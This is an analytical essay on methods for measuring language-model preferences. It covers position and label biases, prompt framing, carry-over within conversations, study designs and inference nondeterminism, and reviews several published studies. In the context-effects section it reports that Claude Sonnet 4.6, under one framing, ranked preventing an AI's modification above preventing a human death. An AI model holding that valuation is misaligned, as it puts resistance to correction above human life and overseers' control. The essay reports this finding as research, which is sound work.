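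Anthropic compared the standard prompt with five alternatives to test whether the ranking depended on the question. One was a casual paraphrase, another said that other agents would complete the leftover tasks, and the other three asked for the most enjoyable, most engaging and most helpful task, respectively. Excluding the helpful version, the rankings from different framings correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.89. The helpful version's ranking correlated at only 0.48 with the ranking of preferred tasks. Anthropic concludes that the preferences are fairly robust to rewording and differ from the model's view of what is most helpful.

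The second conclusion is well supported, because 0.48 is far below the other correlations. It is harder to judge how much the other framings changed the ranking, because Anthropic doesn't report how well two runs of the same prompt agree. With 50 comparisons per task, each score has a sampling error of at least 0.28 in log-odds. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, two runs of the same prompt would have a correlation of about 0.76, so most of the differences between framings could be noise. If the standard deviation were 1, the correlation would be about 0.93, and the framings would account for more of the differences.

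Preferences correlated most strongly with how helpful, harmless and difficult a separate model judged the tasks to be. Mythos Preview had the strongest preference for difficult tasks among the models tested. Descriptions of difficult tasks may be longer or more detailed, so the wording could contribute to this preference. But follow-up tests on some favorite tasks support the idea that complexity matters. Mythos Preview's preference was as strong for inventing a system of music or mathematics as for inventing a language, but much weaker when the language task was reduced to a simple vocabulary list.

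In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 instead had a weak preference for easier tasks. That test also included an option to do nothing, with its Elo score set to zero, so a negative score meant that the model would rather do nothing than do the task. An ordinary ranking has no such zero point, so readers can't tell from it whether the model would choose the last-place task over doing nothing. The earlier and later tests used different tasks, so the change in preferred difficulty may not come entirely from the models.

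Later cards appear to have kept the same two-part structure. *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a review of the Claude Opus 4.8 card, covers task preferences and then trade-offs. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the welfare assessment for Claude Mythos 5.2 "contained few surprises", though this describes its findings rather than its method.

### Position effects in 20 models

Wang and colleagues estimated the position effect and subtracted it. They randomized the order for each query and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with one position term for all of a model's choices within a set of tasks. They report this term in Elo points, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of being chosen by ten.

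In one experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer. The questions came from a set of 200, most of them from Quora. In another experiment, each model chose between tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of work from 44 occupations. The table converts the position terms for eight of the models into the share of choices that would go to the first option if the model preferred both equally.

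| Model | Questions | Occupational tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | over 99% |
| Mistral Large | 20% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 52% |

Llama 3.3 70B had the largest position term, 964 points on the occupational tasks, whereas the gap between a model's most and least preferred types of question was typically just over 600 points. In the notation used earlier, 964 points is *a* = 5.5. If all the tasks were equally attractive, the model would choose the second one only about three times in 720 comparisons. Its fitted preferences therefore depend on the small number of comparisons in which it chose the second task.

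The direction of the effect differed between the two experiments for 11 of the 20 models. Some of these had a term close to zero in one experiment, but Mistral Large, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had large terms in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer task descriptions may amplify position effects. That could explain why the effects tended to be larger for the occupational tasks, but not why they reversed. The request was also worded differently in the two experiments. In both, the first option was always labeled A, so the terms combine the effects of position and letter.

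If the position effect can reverse between two sets of tasks, it may also vary between pairs within one set, and a single term could not capture that variation. Each occupational task appeared in only eight comparisons, so scores for individual tasks are much less certain than sector averages, which are each based on 160 comparisons.

Models that reasoned before answering had smaller position terms on average: 94 points for questions and 101 for occupational tasks, compared with 230 and 417 for the other models. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model consider both options more fully. This is plausible, but the reasoning models were also generally more capable, and the study didn't test the same model with and without reasoning.

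Position effects also complicate the finding that more capable models have more coherent preferences. Wang and colleagues measured coherence by counting cycles in the raw choices, before correcting for position. When the order of options is random, a model that always picks the first option produces as many cycles as one that chooses at random. When they excluded models with position terms of 200 points or more, the correlation between capability and cycles on the occupational tasks was only −0.25 and no longer statistically significant. On the questions, it weakened from −0.67 to −0.60.

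They prefer the results for all the models, arguing that cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for studying how a model behaves, since someone could exploit the cycles either way. But the results are less convincing as evidence about underlying preferences, because the position of the options alone can create cycles.

The same problem could affect Anthropic's comparison of models. If Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had the same position effects in Anthropic's test as on the Quora questions, averaging over random orders would shrink small score differences to about 55% of their true size for Sonnet 4.6 and 81% for Opus 4.6. Sampling noise would then make up a larger share of Sonnet 4.6's scores and weaken their correlation with difficulty. Anthropic reports that this correlation seems to rise with capability, and weaker position effects in more capable models could account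 for part of the rise.

### Choices that the model has to act on

Many preference tests ask only for a stated choice, but Wang and colleagues told the model to write A or B on the first line and then carry out the task it chose. They compared this to economics experiments that give people what they choose, so that they have a reason to choose what they really want. Anthropic's standard task prompt also asked the model to complete the task it chose.

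This may not give a language model a similar incentive, since it is unclear whether doing a tedious task is a burden to a model. The requirement at least makes the choice more like one in ordinary use. It can't remove the influence of the prompt, because the model still commits to a letter before it starts the work. Sonnet 4.5 had a position term of −639 points on the occupational tasks even though it had to begin whichever task it picked.

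Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared stated interests with behavior over a longer session. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three differently worded prompts 100 times each. They then placed each model in a text-based environment with four rooms of letters. The letters in one room covered the model's stated interests, and those in the other three contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and hostile criticism, respectively. They randomized which room had which theme and the order of the letters within each room.

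In the first condition, the model could explore freely. In the second, it had to pay to enter rooms after it had read four letters, and the room with its favorite topics cost ten times as much as the one with criticism. In the third, the model earned money for entering rooms, and it earned ten times as much for the criticism room as for the favorite-topics room. The table shows the average number of letters read per session, with favorite topics first and criticism second.

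| Model | Free exploration | Favorite topics cost most | Criticism paid most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Without incentives, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favored the topics they had said they liked, while Sonnet 3.7 read about the same number of letters in every room. Opus 4 still read the most letters on its favorite topics under both kinds of incentive, but the rewards drew Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 to the critical letters. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that stated preferences and behavior supported each other to a notable degree, though more so in some models and conditions than in others.

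These sessions deliberately did not use a fresh context for each choice. The model's context included its last 100 actions, its descriptions of the rooms and its diary entries, so each letter it chose could influence the next choice. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 often got stuck in loops, repeating an action or waiting because they treated everything as already read. The number of sessions, ten per condition, is therefore a better measure of the sample size than the number of letters.

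Each model's first choice of room in a session is a cleaner test, because its context contained no earlier choices at that point. The charges and rewards had not started either, so all 30 sessions with each model began in the same way. Opus 4 chose its favorite topics first in 23 sessions and Sonnet 4 in 26, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance. These two models' preference for the topics they had named can't be just a result of repeating an earlier choice, though both had already written a description of each room.

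A second experiment did use a separate call for each question. Tagliabue and Dung gave the three Claude models and a version of Llama 3.1 70B a 42-item questionnaire about aspects of well-being, such as autonomy and purpose in life. They then repeated it with irrelevant changes to the prompt. In one version, the model had to add a flower emoji after every word. In others, it first rated a fictional dialogue for publication or was told to dislike cats. Some patterns remained consistent, but the answers generally changed, and carry-over between items can't explain those changes because each question had its own call.

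### The format of the answer and the job around it

The answer format can also change a model's apparent preferences. An experiment with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared free-form answers with structured output, which forced the model to select one of the options. Both models chose between two tasks at a time from a set of 12, which included harmful tasks and an option to do nothing. Each comparison used five prompt templates. With the score for doing nothing set to zero, the fitted scores had the same sign in both formats, but their sizes sometimes differed by more than the margin of error.

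Part of the reason may be that both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could answer freely, while the forced format made them pick one. The free format also let the models reason before they chose. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but the scores still depended on the format even with several templates.

Even the zero point can depend on how the options are presented. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked doing nothing above some sequences of two tasks, although it had ranked each of those tasks above doing nothing individually. A model might reasonably want to do one task but not two, so a positive score in a test of single tasks does not guarantee that the model would choose more of the same work over stopping.

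In one study, Trhlik and colleagues had five models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. They varied the purpose of each comparison by presenting it either as a plain question or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models reasoned for up to 768 tokens before choosing, and each pair appeared 20 times in each order.

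The researchers first dropped the roughly 20% of trials in which swapping the options changed the choice. They then compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and found a significant difference in 37% of the 300 cases. They also tested how paraphrasing the question and changing the temperature affected Llama 3.3 70B.

| Change to the prompt or settings (Llama 3.3 70B) | Significant differences | Share |
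|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

About 5% of such tests would be significant by chance, so the temperature result is what one would expect if temperature had no effect. Three paraphrase differences out of 30 could easily be chance too, but the context result could not. These percentages count detectable differences without measuring their size. They still suggest that a test can pass a paraphrase check and yet give different answers when the same question serves a different purpose.

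A second study largely followed the design of *Utility Engineering* and presented each pair of its 50 outcomes in both orders. Rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, so the broad order was very stable. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Under the school-essay framing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of an AI above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions under the video-script framing and for none under the other three framings.

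The relative values of outcomes varied more across contexts than their ranks did. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues calculated the ratio of the two utilities in each of the five contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Random variation inflates this figure, because the largest and smallest of five noisy estimates would differ even if context had no effect. On average, the ratios from two contexts differed by a factor of 1.55.

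These shifts could occur without any change in the model's own preferences. A model writing a Reddit post may choose the country that suits the post or its likely readers. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in the model's estimate of what the user expects. The difference may not matter for predicting what a model will write, but it matters much more for a claim about the model's values.

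All five models ranked countries in the Global North higher when asked the plain question than they did on average across the contexts, and lower than average when writing a video script. Even a standalone answer to the plain question therefore reflects a particular framing rather than a neutral midpoint.

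## How to run a fresh-context preference test, and what it cannot control

None of the published tests compared above is reported to have combined fresh contexts, both option orders and both label mappings, although a short script can do all three.

### One query per conversation

The script sends each pairwise query in a fresh context. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, measured how earlier judgments in the same context affect a model's answers. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave yes/no judgments on 63 items, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production. They judged each item alone and after 5 to 50 inserted turns of similar judgments, answering ten times per condition. With the added history, the majority answer was different in 15.3% of comparisons. Some of those differences must be sampling noise, because when a model's answers are split almost evenly, the majority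 can easily change from one set of ten to the next.

An API request has a fresh context if it leaves out the earlier turns and any feature that stores the conversation is off. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, relied on this. It used the gateway OpenRouter, whose optional session identifier only groups requests for routing and monitoring.

Chat websites are harder to control. When a user turns on "Reference chat history", ChatGPT can draw on past conversations to personalize its answers. A temporary chat doesn't necessarily prevent this. Zahn (2026), in the Notebookcheck news report *ChatGPT*, describes an August 2026 update that lets temporary chats use saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Temporary Chat FAQ*, users can't change the personalization setting after the conversation starts, and ChatGPT may still use limited information from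 earlier chats for safety. Saving a temporary chat also turns it into a regular one, which can influence later answers if memory is on.

Every query should carry the same system prompt, and the researcher should publish it. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the prompt contained something like the welfare-team sentence in Anthropic's trade-offs. In *GUIDE-LLM*, a reporting checklist for behavioral and social science, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to report the system instructions, the exact prompts, the number of runs, and whether the model had persistent memory or ran in an ongoing chat. They also ask for the exact model version and the date of access. Temkit notes that the API names for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 carry no date, so a later run under the same name could reach an updated model.

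### Orders, labels and wordings

The test needs to present each pair of options in all four combinations of option order and label mapping. Averaging the log-odds across the four combinations then cancels any constant bias toward a position or a letter.

The researcher should also write several versions of the question and of each option. Kreutner and colleagues report that only 66% of Llama-3.3-70B's survey answers, and 16% of Llama-3.1-8B's, were fully robust to paraphrasing. The versions should vary in length and detail, because averaging won't remove an advantage that every version shares.

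If the API doesn't return token probabilities, the researcher has to sample several answers at a temperature above zero to see how strongly the model leans. New wordings usually make better use of those samples than exact repeats do. If *w*² is the variance between wordings and *s*² the variance between repeats of one wording, an average over *W* wordings with *R* repeats each has variance

*w*²/*W* + *s*²/(*WR*).

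Asking five wordings once each takes the same number of queries as asking one wording five times, but it cuts the variance that wording adds to the average result to a fifth. The researcher still needs to repeat some wordings exactly, to separate variation between wordings from variation between answers to the same wording.

### Saturation and refusals

A pilot of a few hundred queries can show whether the model is saturated. If the near-certain answer stays with the same option in all four prompts, token probabilities or a sweetening series might show how strong the preference is. If the answer instead follows the option's letter or position, repeating the same prompts more won't help much, and the test may need a different answer format.

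Replies that choose neither option need to be counted separately for each pair, order and label mapping. In Temkit's experiment, 7.1% of replies were unusable, and the rate was higher without a history (9.7%) than with one (6.3% to 7.4%). Many of the unusable replies came from Claude Opus 4.6, which gave replies too verbose or conditional to classify 22% of the time. Temkit dropped the unusable replies and got an overall standardized effect of −0.17, but the effect could have been anywhere from −0.03 to −0.32, depending on what the missing answers would have been.

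The program that reads the replies can also distort the result. Temkit's first version recognized "no" more readily than "yes", and correcting this changed the estimated effect from −0.14 to −0.17 on the same data. Anyone running a preference test should check the program's readings by hand on a sample of replies from each order and label mapping.

### Fitting the choices and calculating the uncertainty

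The researcher can then fit a Bradley–Terry model with terms for position and label:

log-odds of choosing *i* over *j* = *b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ + *ua* + *vc*,

where *u* is +1 if option *i* comes first and −1 if it comes second, and *v* is +1 if its label is A and −1 if it is B. The position and label effects reported earlier sometimes varied with the content, so it is worth checking whether *a* and *c* differ between kinds of pair.

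Standard software usually treats every answer as independent, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Suppose a model chooses the poem over the program in 60% of 1,000 answers. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 63%. But if the answers came from five wordings, with rates of 45%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 75%, a 95% interval based on the variation between wordings runs from 46% to 74%, so the result may not hold for a sixth wording.

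The same applies to items. Temkit had 8,387 scores, but they came from only 63 items, and scores for the same item tended to be similar, so Temkit estimates that they held about as much information as 870 independent scores. For comments that the models had to moderate, an ordinary test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁷, but when Temkit resampled whole items, the confidence interval included zero.

A claim about a category of tasks needs a standard error that accounts for variation between tasks. If a researcher compares 25 creative tasks with 25 technical ones, and task scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 0.28. More queries about the same 50 tasks won't reduce it.

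### The cost of testing 50 items

Fifty items make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. Two orders, two label mappings and five repeats bring the total to

1,225 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 24,500 queries.

At 150 tokens per query, that is about 3.7 million input tokens. Using a different wording for each of the five repeats doesn't change the total, but running five repeats of each of five wordings would take 122,500 queries.

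Temkit describes fresh contexts as the more expensive choice because they give up prompt caching, which lets a server reuse its work on earlier text. For short queries, though, fresh contexts can be cheaper. One pass through the 1,225 pairs takes about 184,000 input tokens in fresh contexts. A single conversation would take about 113 million, before any discount for cached text, because each query resends the history.

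The table compares some designs that take less compute. The last column gives the smallest possible sampling error of an item's score, in log-odds, assuming evenly matched options and no position or label effect.

| Design | Pairs | Queries per pair | Total queries | Smallest sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, full crossing, five repeats | 1,225 | 20 | 24,500 | 0.06 |
| Each item in ten pairs, full crossing, five repeats | 250 | 20 | 5,000 | 0.14 |
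| All pairs, each order and label mapping once | 1,225 | 4 | 4,900 | 0.14 |
| All pairs, order and labels at random | 1,225 | 1 | 1,225 | 0.29 |

Strong position effects make all of these errors larger. With a position term of 3, they would be about 2.4 times as large.

A researcher who randomizes the order and labels for each query doesn't have to run every version of every pair. Even one query per pair gives usable scores, since each of the 50 items still appears in 49 comparisons. But some pairs will be unbalanced by chance. With five random queries per pair, about 77 of the 1,225 pairs would have the same option first every time.

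The loss of precision grows with the position effect. For two options with a score difference of 0.5, a raw win rate from queries in randomized order needs 1.25 times as many queries as one from balanced order to reach the same precision when *a* = 1, and five times as many when *a* = 3. Fitting a position term recovers much of the lost precision. But with only one query per pair, the researcher can't check whether the position effect differs from pair to pair.

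Sampling a subset of pairs cuts the total further, and it works as long as the pairs link all 50 items, directly or through other items. The second and third designs use about the same amount of compute and have nearly the same sampling error. The second shows the position effect for each of its pairs, while the third compares every item with 49 others, so an odd reaction to one pairing affects the results less. A reasonable compromise is the third design with the extra repeats added for a few dozen pairs.

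### When the questions have to share a conversation

Sometimes a researcher has to ask several questions in one conversation, for example because a product doesn't let them clear its context. Randomizing the order then keeps any one question from always following another, but it doesn't recover the standalone answers, as the repetition model showed. The average over these orders describes the model's choices after a random selection of the other test questions, so it is useful only if the researcher wants to know that.

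Balancing the earlier answers doesn't solve the problem either. In Temkit's experiment, the rate of "no" fell by 11 percentage points after histories that were 90% "no", by 10 after evenly balanced ones and by 5 after histories that were 90% "yes". Temkit describes the overall drift as toward "no", but under the paper's own definition of the score, all three changes are toward "yes". In the two models for which Temkit measured token probabilities, "yes" also became more likely after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories.

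Medical researchers face a similar problem in crossover trials, where each patient receives several treatments in turn and one treatment may still be active when the next begins. They often use a Latin square, in which every treatment appears once in each place. Williams designs also balance which treatment comes immediately before which. With four questions, the two could look like this:

| Conversation | Latin square | Williams design |
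|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 1, 3, 2 |

In this Latin square, question 1 comes immediately before question 2 in three of the four conversations, so any carry-over from question 1 would distort the results for question 2. In the Williams design, each question immediately follows every other question exactly once.

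Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed that *n* sequences are enough to balance *n* questions when *n* is even, and 2*n* when it is odd. The three pairs made from a poem, a program and a letter therefore need six conversations, one for each possible order. The 1,225 pairs would need 2,450 conversations of 1,225 questions each, or about three million answers, so the design is only practical for small sets of questions.

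A Latin square removes the effect of a question's place in the conversation if that effect is the same for all questions and any carry-over does not depend on which question came before. A Williams design lets the researcher estimate and subtract carry-over from the preceding question. The usual analysis assumes that only the immediately preceding question matters and that its effect is the same whichever question follows. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* (Jiang and Chinchilli, 2026) uses this assumption because it is practical and common, but acknowledges that it may not match the biology.

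The assumption that only the last turn matters is even harder to defend for language models, because every earlier turn stays in the context. In Temkit's tests of Llama 3.2 3B, lengthening the history from five turns to fifty raised the probability of "yes" by a further 0.04 after mostly-"no" histories and 0.13 after mostly-"yes" ones. A Williams design also balances only the questions, and the experiments with inserted answers showed that the answer itself can change what comes next.

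The safest analysis still uses only the answer to the first question of each conversation, because this requires no assumption about carry-over. With eight questions per conversation, it discards seven-eighths of the answers, and each question has to come first in enough conversations.

The researcher should choose this analysis before seeing the data. Some medical researchers have recommended testing for carry-over and, if the test finds any, using only the data from the first period. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, warn that this gives biased estimates. The test is most likely to find carry-over when the first answers happen to be unusual, which is when they are most misleading on their own. Suppose there is no carry-over, the true rate is 50%, and the researcher has 100 first answers and 100 later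 ones. When the test wrongly finds a difference, the rate among the first answers is off by about eight percentage points on average.

Trials can also put a "washout" period between treatments so that the first one wears off. Asking a model unrelated questions between preference questions is a doubtful substitute, because its earlier answers stay in the context.

### A diagnostic arm for carry-over

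A researcher can measure carry-over directly by adding a diagnostic arm, in which the model answers the same queries both in a shared conversation and in fresh contexts. For the 50-item test, this arm might use 30 of the pairs. The script runs 40 conversations, each containing all 30 pairs in a new random order, with the option order and labels randomized too. It then sends each of those 1,200 queries again in a fresh context, with the same wording, option order and labels. The difference between the two sets of answers is the carry-over estimate.

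The researcher should average the absolute differences across pairs, because carry-over may favor an option in one pair and count against it in another. This average will also include chance differences, which occur even between identical runs. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, when Gemini answered the questionnaire twice in the same order, up to 14% of the simulated people changed their answer to a given item. With a random order, up to 32% did. Without the repeated same-order runs, readers might have attributed the whole 32% to order.

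A second set of 1,200 fresh answers provides the same reference for a preference test and brings the diagnostic arm to 3,600 queries. Suppose the root-mean-square difference over the pairs is 16 percentage points between conversation and fresh answers and 11 between the two fresh sets. The estimated carry-over is then √(16² − 11²) ≈ 12 points. With 40 answers per pair in each set, the estimate for any single pair could easily be off by 20 points, so the arm measures the overall size of carry-over better than its effect on a particular pair.

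A further condition with an unrelated history could show how much of the difference comes from having any history. Temkit replaced 50 earlier judgments, half "yes" and half "no", with 50 factual exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France. On the code-review items, the average shift fell from 30 percentage points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the shift therefore depended on the earlier turns being judgments, but the unrelated history still had a clear effect on Llama.

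*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) uses a related design. It first gives the model one trial per call, then copies the model's own previous trials into each new prompt, and finally presents a whole task in one prompt. This lets researchers compare the effect of seeing earlier trials with the effect of seeing all trials at once.

The carry-over estimate belongs in the results, but Armstrong's experiments showed that it may not hold for another model, release or system prompt. A researcher who changes any of these would need to repeat the diagnostic arm.

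### What every fresh context has in common

The system prompt, the instruction to answer with a letter, and any wording that the versions share appear in every query, so they can affect every answer. Running the test 24,500 times makes the estimate more precise but no less dependent on these features. The only way to measure their effect is to vary them, at least for a subset of the pairs.

The repeats also all come from one model's answer distribution, much like asking one person the same question many times and erasing their memory each time. *Wrong and More Confident* treats separate API calls as independent observations because nothing carries over between them. That justifies treating repeats of one prompt as independent draws from that model, but not as answers from different models or people. The results support conclusions only about the version of the model tested, under the prompts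 used.

The model may also identify the query as a test, because few users ask an assistant to choose between two unrelated tasks and reply with one letter. The personality experiments by Salecha and colleagues suggest that signs of a survey can be enough to shift the answers. A fresh context removes the clue from the other questions, but not the format or any statement that the query is a test.

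Researchers can make the choice look less like a test by making it part of a real job or asking the model to do the task it picks. If the answers stay the same, it is less likely that the model gave them because it recognized a test. If they change, the cause is harder to identify, because the job also gives the model other reasons to choose one option.

### Noise from the server

Identical requests can give different answers even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that the main cause of the different answers is the number of requests a server processes together, not the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.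 A change in that number can change the order of addition, so the answer to one user's request can depend on how busy the server is.

The lab asked Qwen3-235B to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab used software that added numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

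Small numerical differences have less room to build up when a preference test reads a single letter than when the model reasons before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that nondeterminism was especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. Close choices are also more sensitive to these differences. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible variation in token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8.

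Setting a random seed doesn't prevent this, because a seed controls only the sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Researchers who run an open model themselves can use deterministic software, but it is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput fell 56% when one request in a batch of 11 required deterministic processing, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why live services rarely offer deterministic processing.

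Sending requests one at a time doesn't remove every source of variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) did this and studied one that remains, the server's reuse of stored calculations for text it has already processed. This reuse could slightly affect the diagnostic arm, because a long conversation has more text to reuse than a fresh context does.

Most of this variation should be noise, since the server's load doesn't depend on whether the poem or the program comes first. It could become a bias if the researcher runs all the poem-first queries in the afternoon and all the program-first queries at night. Sending the queries in random order avoids this and spreads the effects of any unannounced change to the model evenly over the conditions.

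### Fresh answers and real conversations

People often use chat models over many turns, so a standalone answer may be a poor guide to what a model does in practice. Removing the history materially changed 44.7% of replies in Tannenbaum's experiment, and Sandhan and colleagues recommend keeping the history in personality tests for this reason. If the aim is to predict behavior in conversations, a fresh context does leave out something important.

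But putting the test questions in one conversation doesn't solve that problem. Hardly any user asks for 30 forced choices in a row, so the result describes the model's behavior in a very unusual conversation. A model might also choose the program after a discussion of software and the poem after a discussion of verse, in which case it has no single conversational preference to measure. Each design answers a different question:

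| Design | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Fresh context, plain query | What does the model choose when nothing precedes the query except the system prompt? |
| Fresh context, choice within a job | What does it choose when the choice serves that purpose? |
| All test questions in one conversation | What does it choose after answering other test questions? |
| Real conversation followed by the query | What does it choose after the kinds of conversation in the sample? |

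The last design is best suited to predicting behavior in use. The researcher collects real conversations, adds the same pairwise query to the end of each, and sends each one as a separate request. Each request then contains a realistic history but none of the other test questions, so the choices can't influence one another. The researcher still needs to test both option orders, both label mappings and several wordings, and the uncertainty calculation has to treat the conversations as a sample too.

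Even with this design, it is hard to tell whether a model chose a task because it prefers the task or because the task fits the conversation. A model that chooses to fix a program after an hour of debugging may be continuing the user's work. Comparing that choice with its answer in a fresh context shows how much the conversation affected the choice, but not whether it changed the model's preference or made fixing the program the more useful next step.
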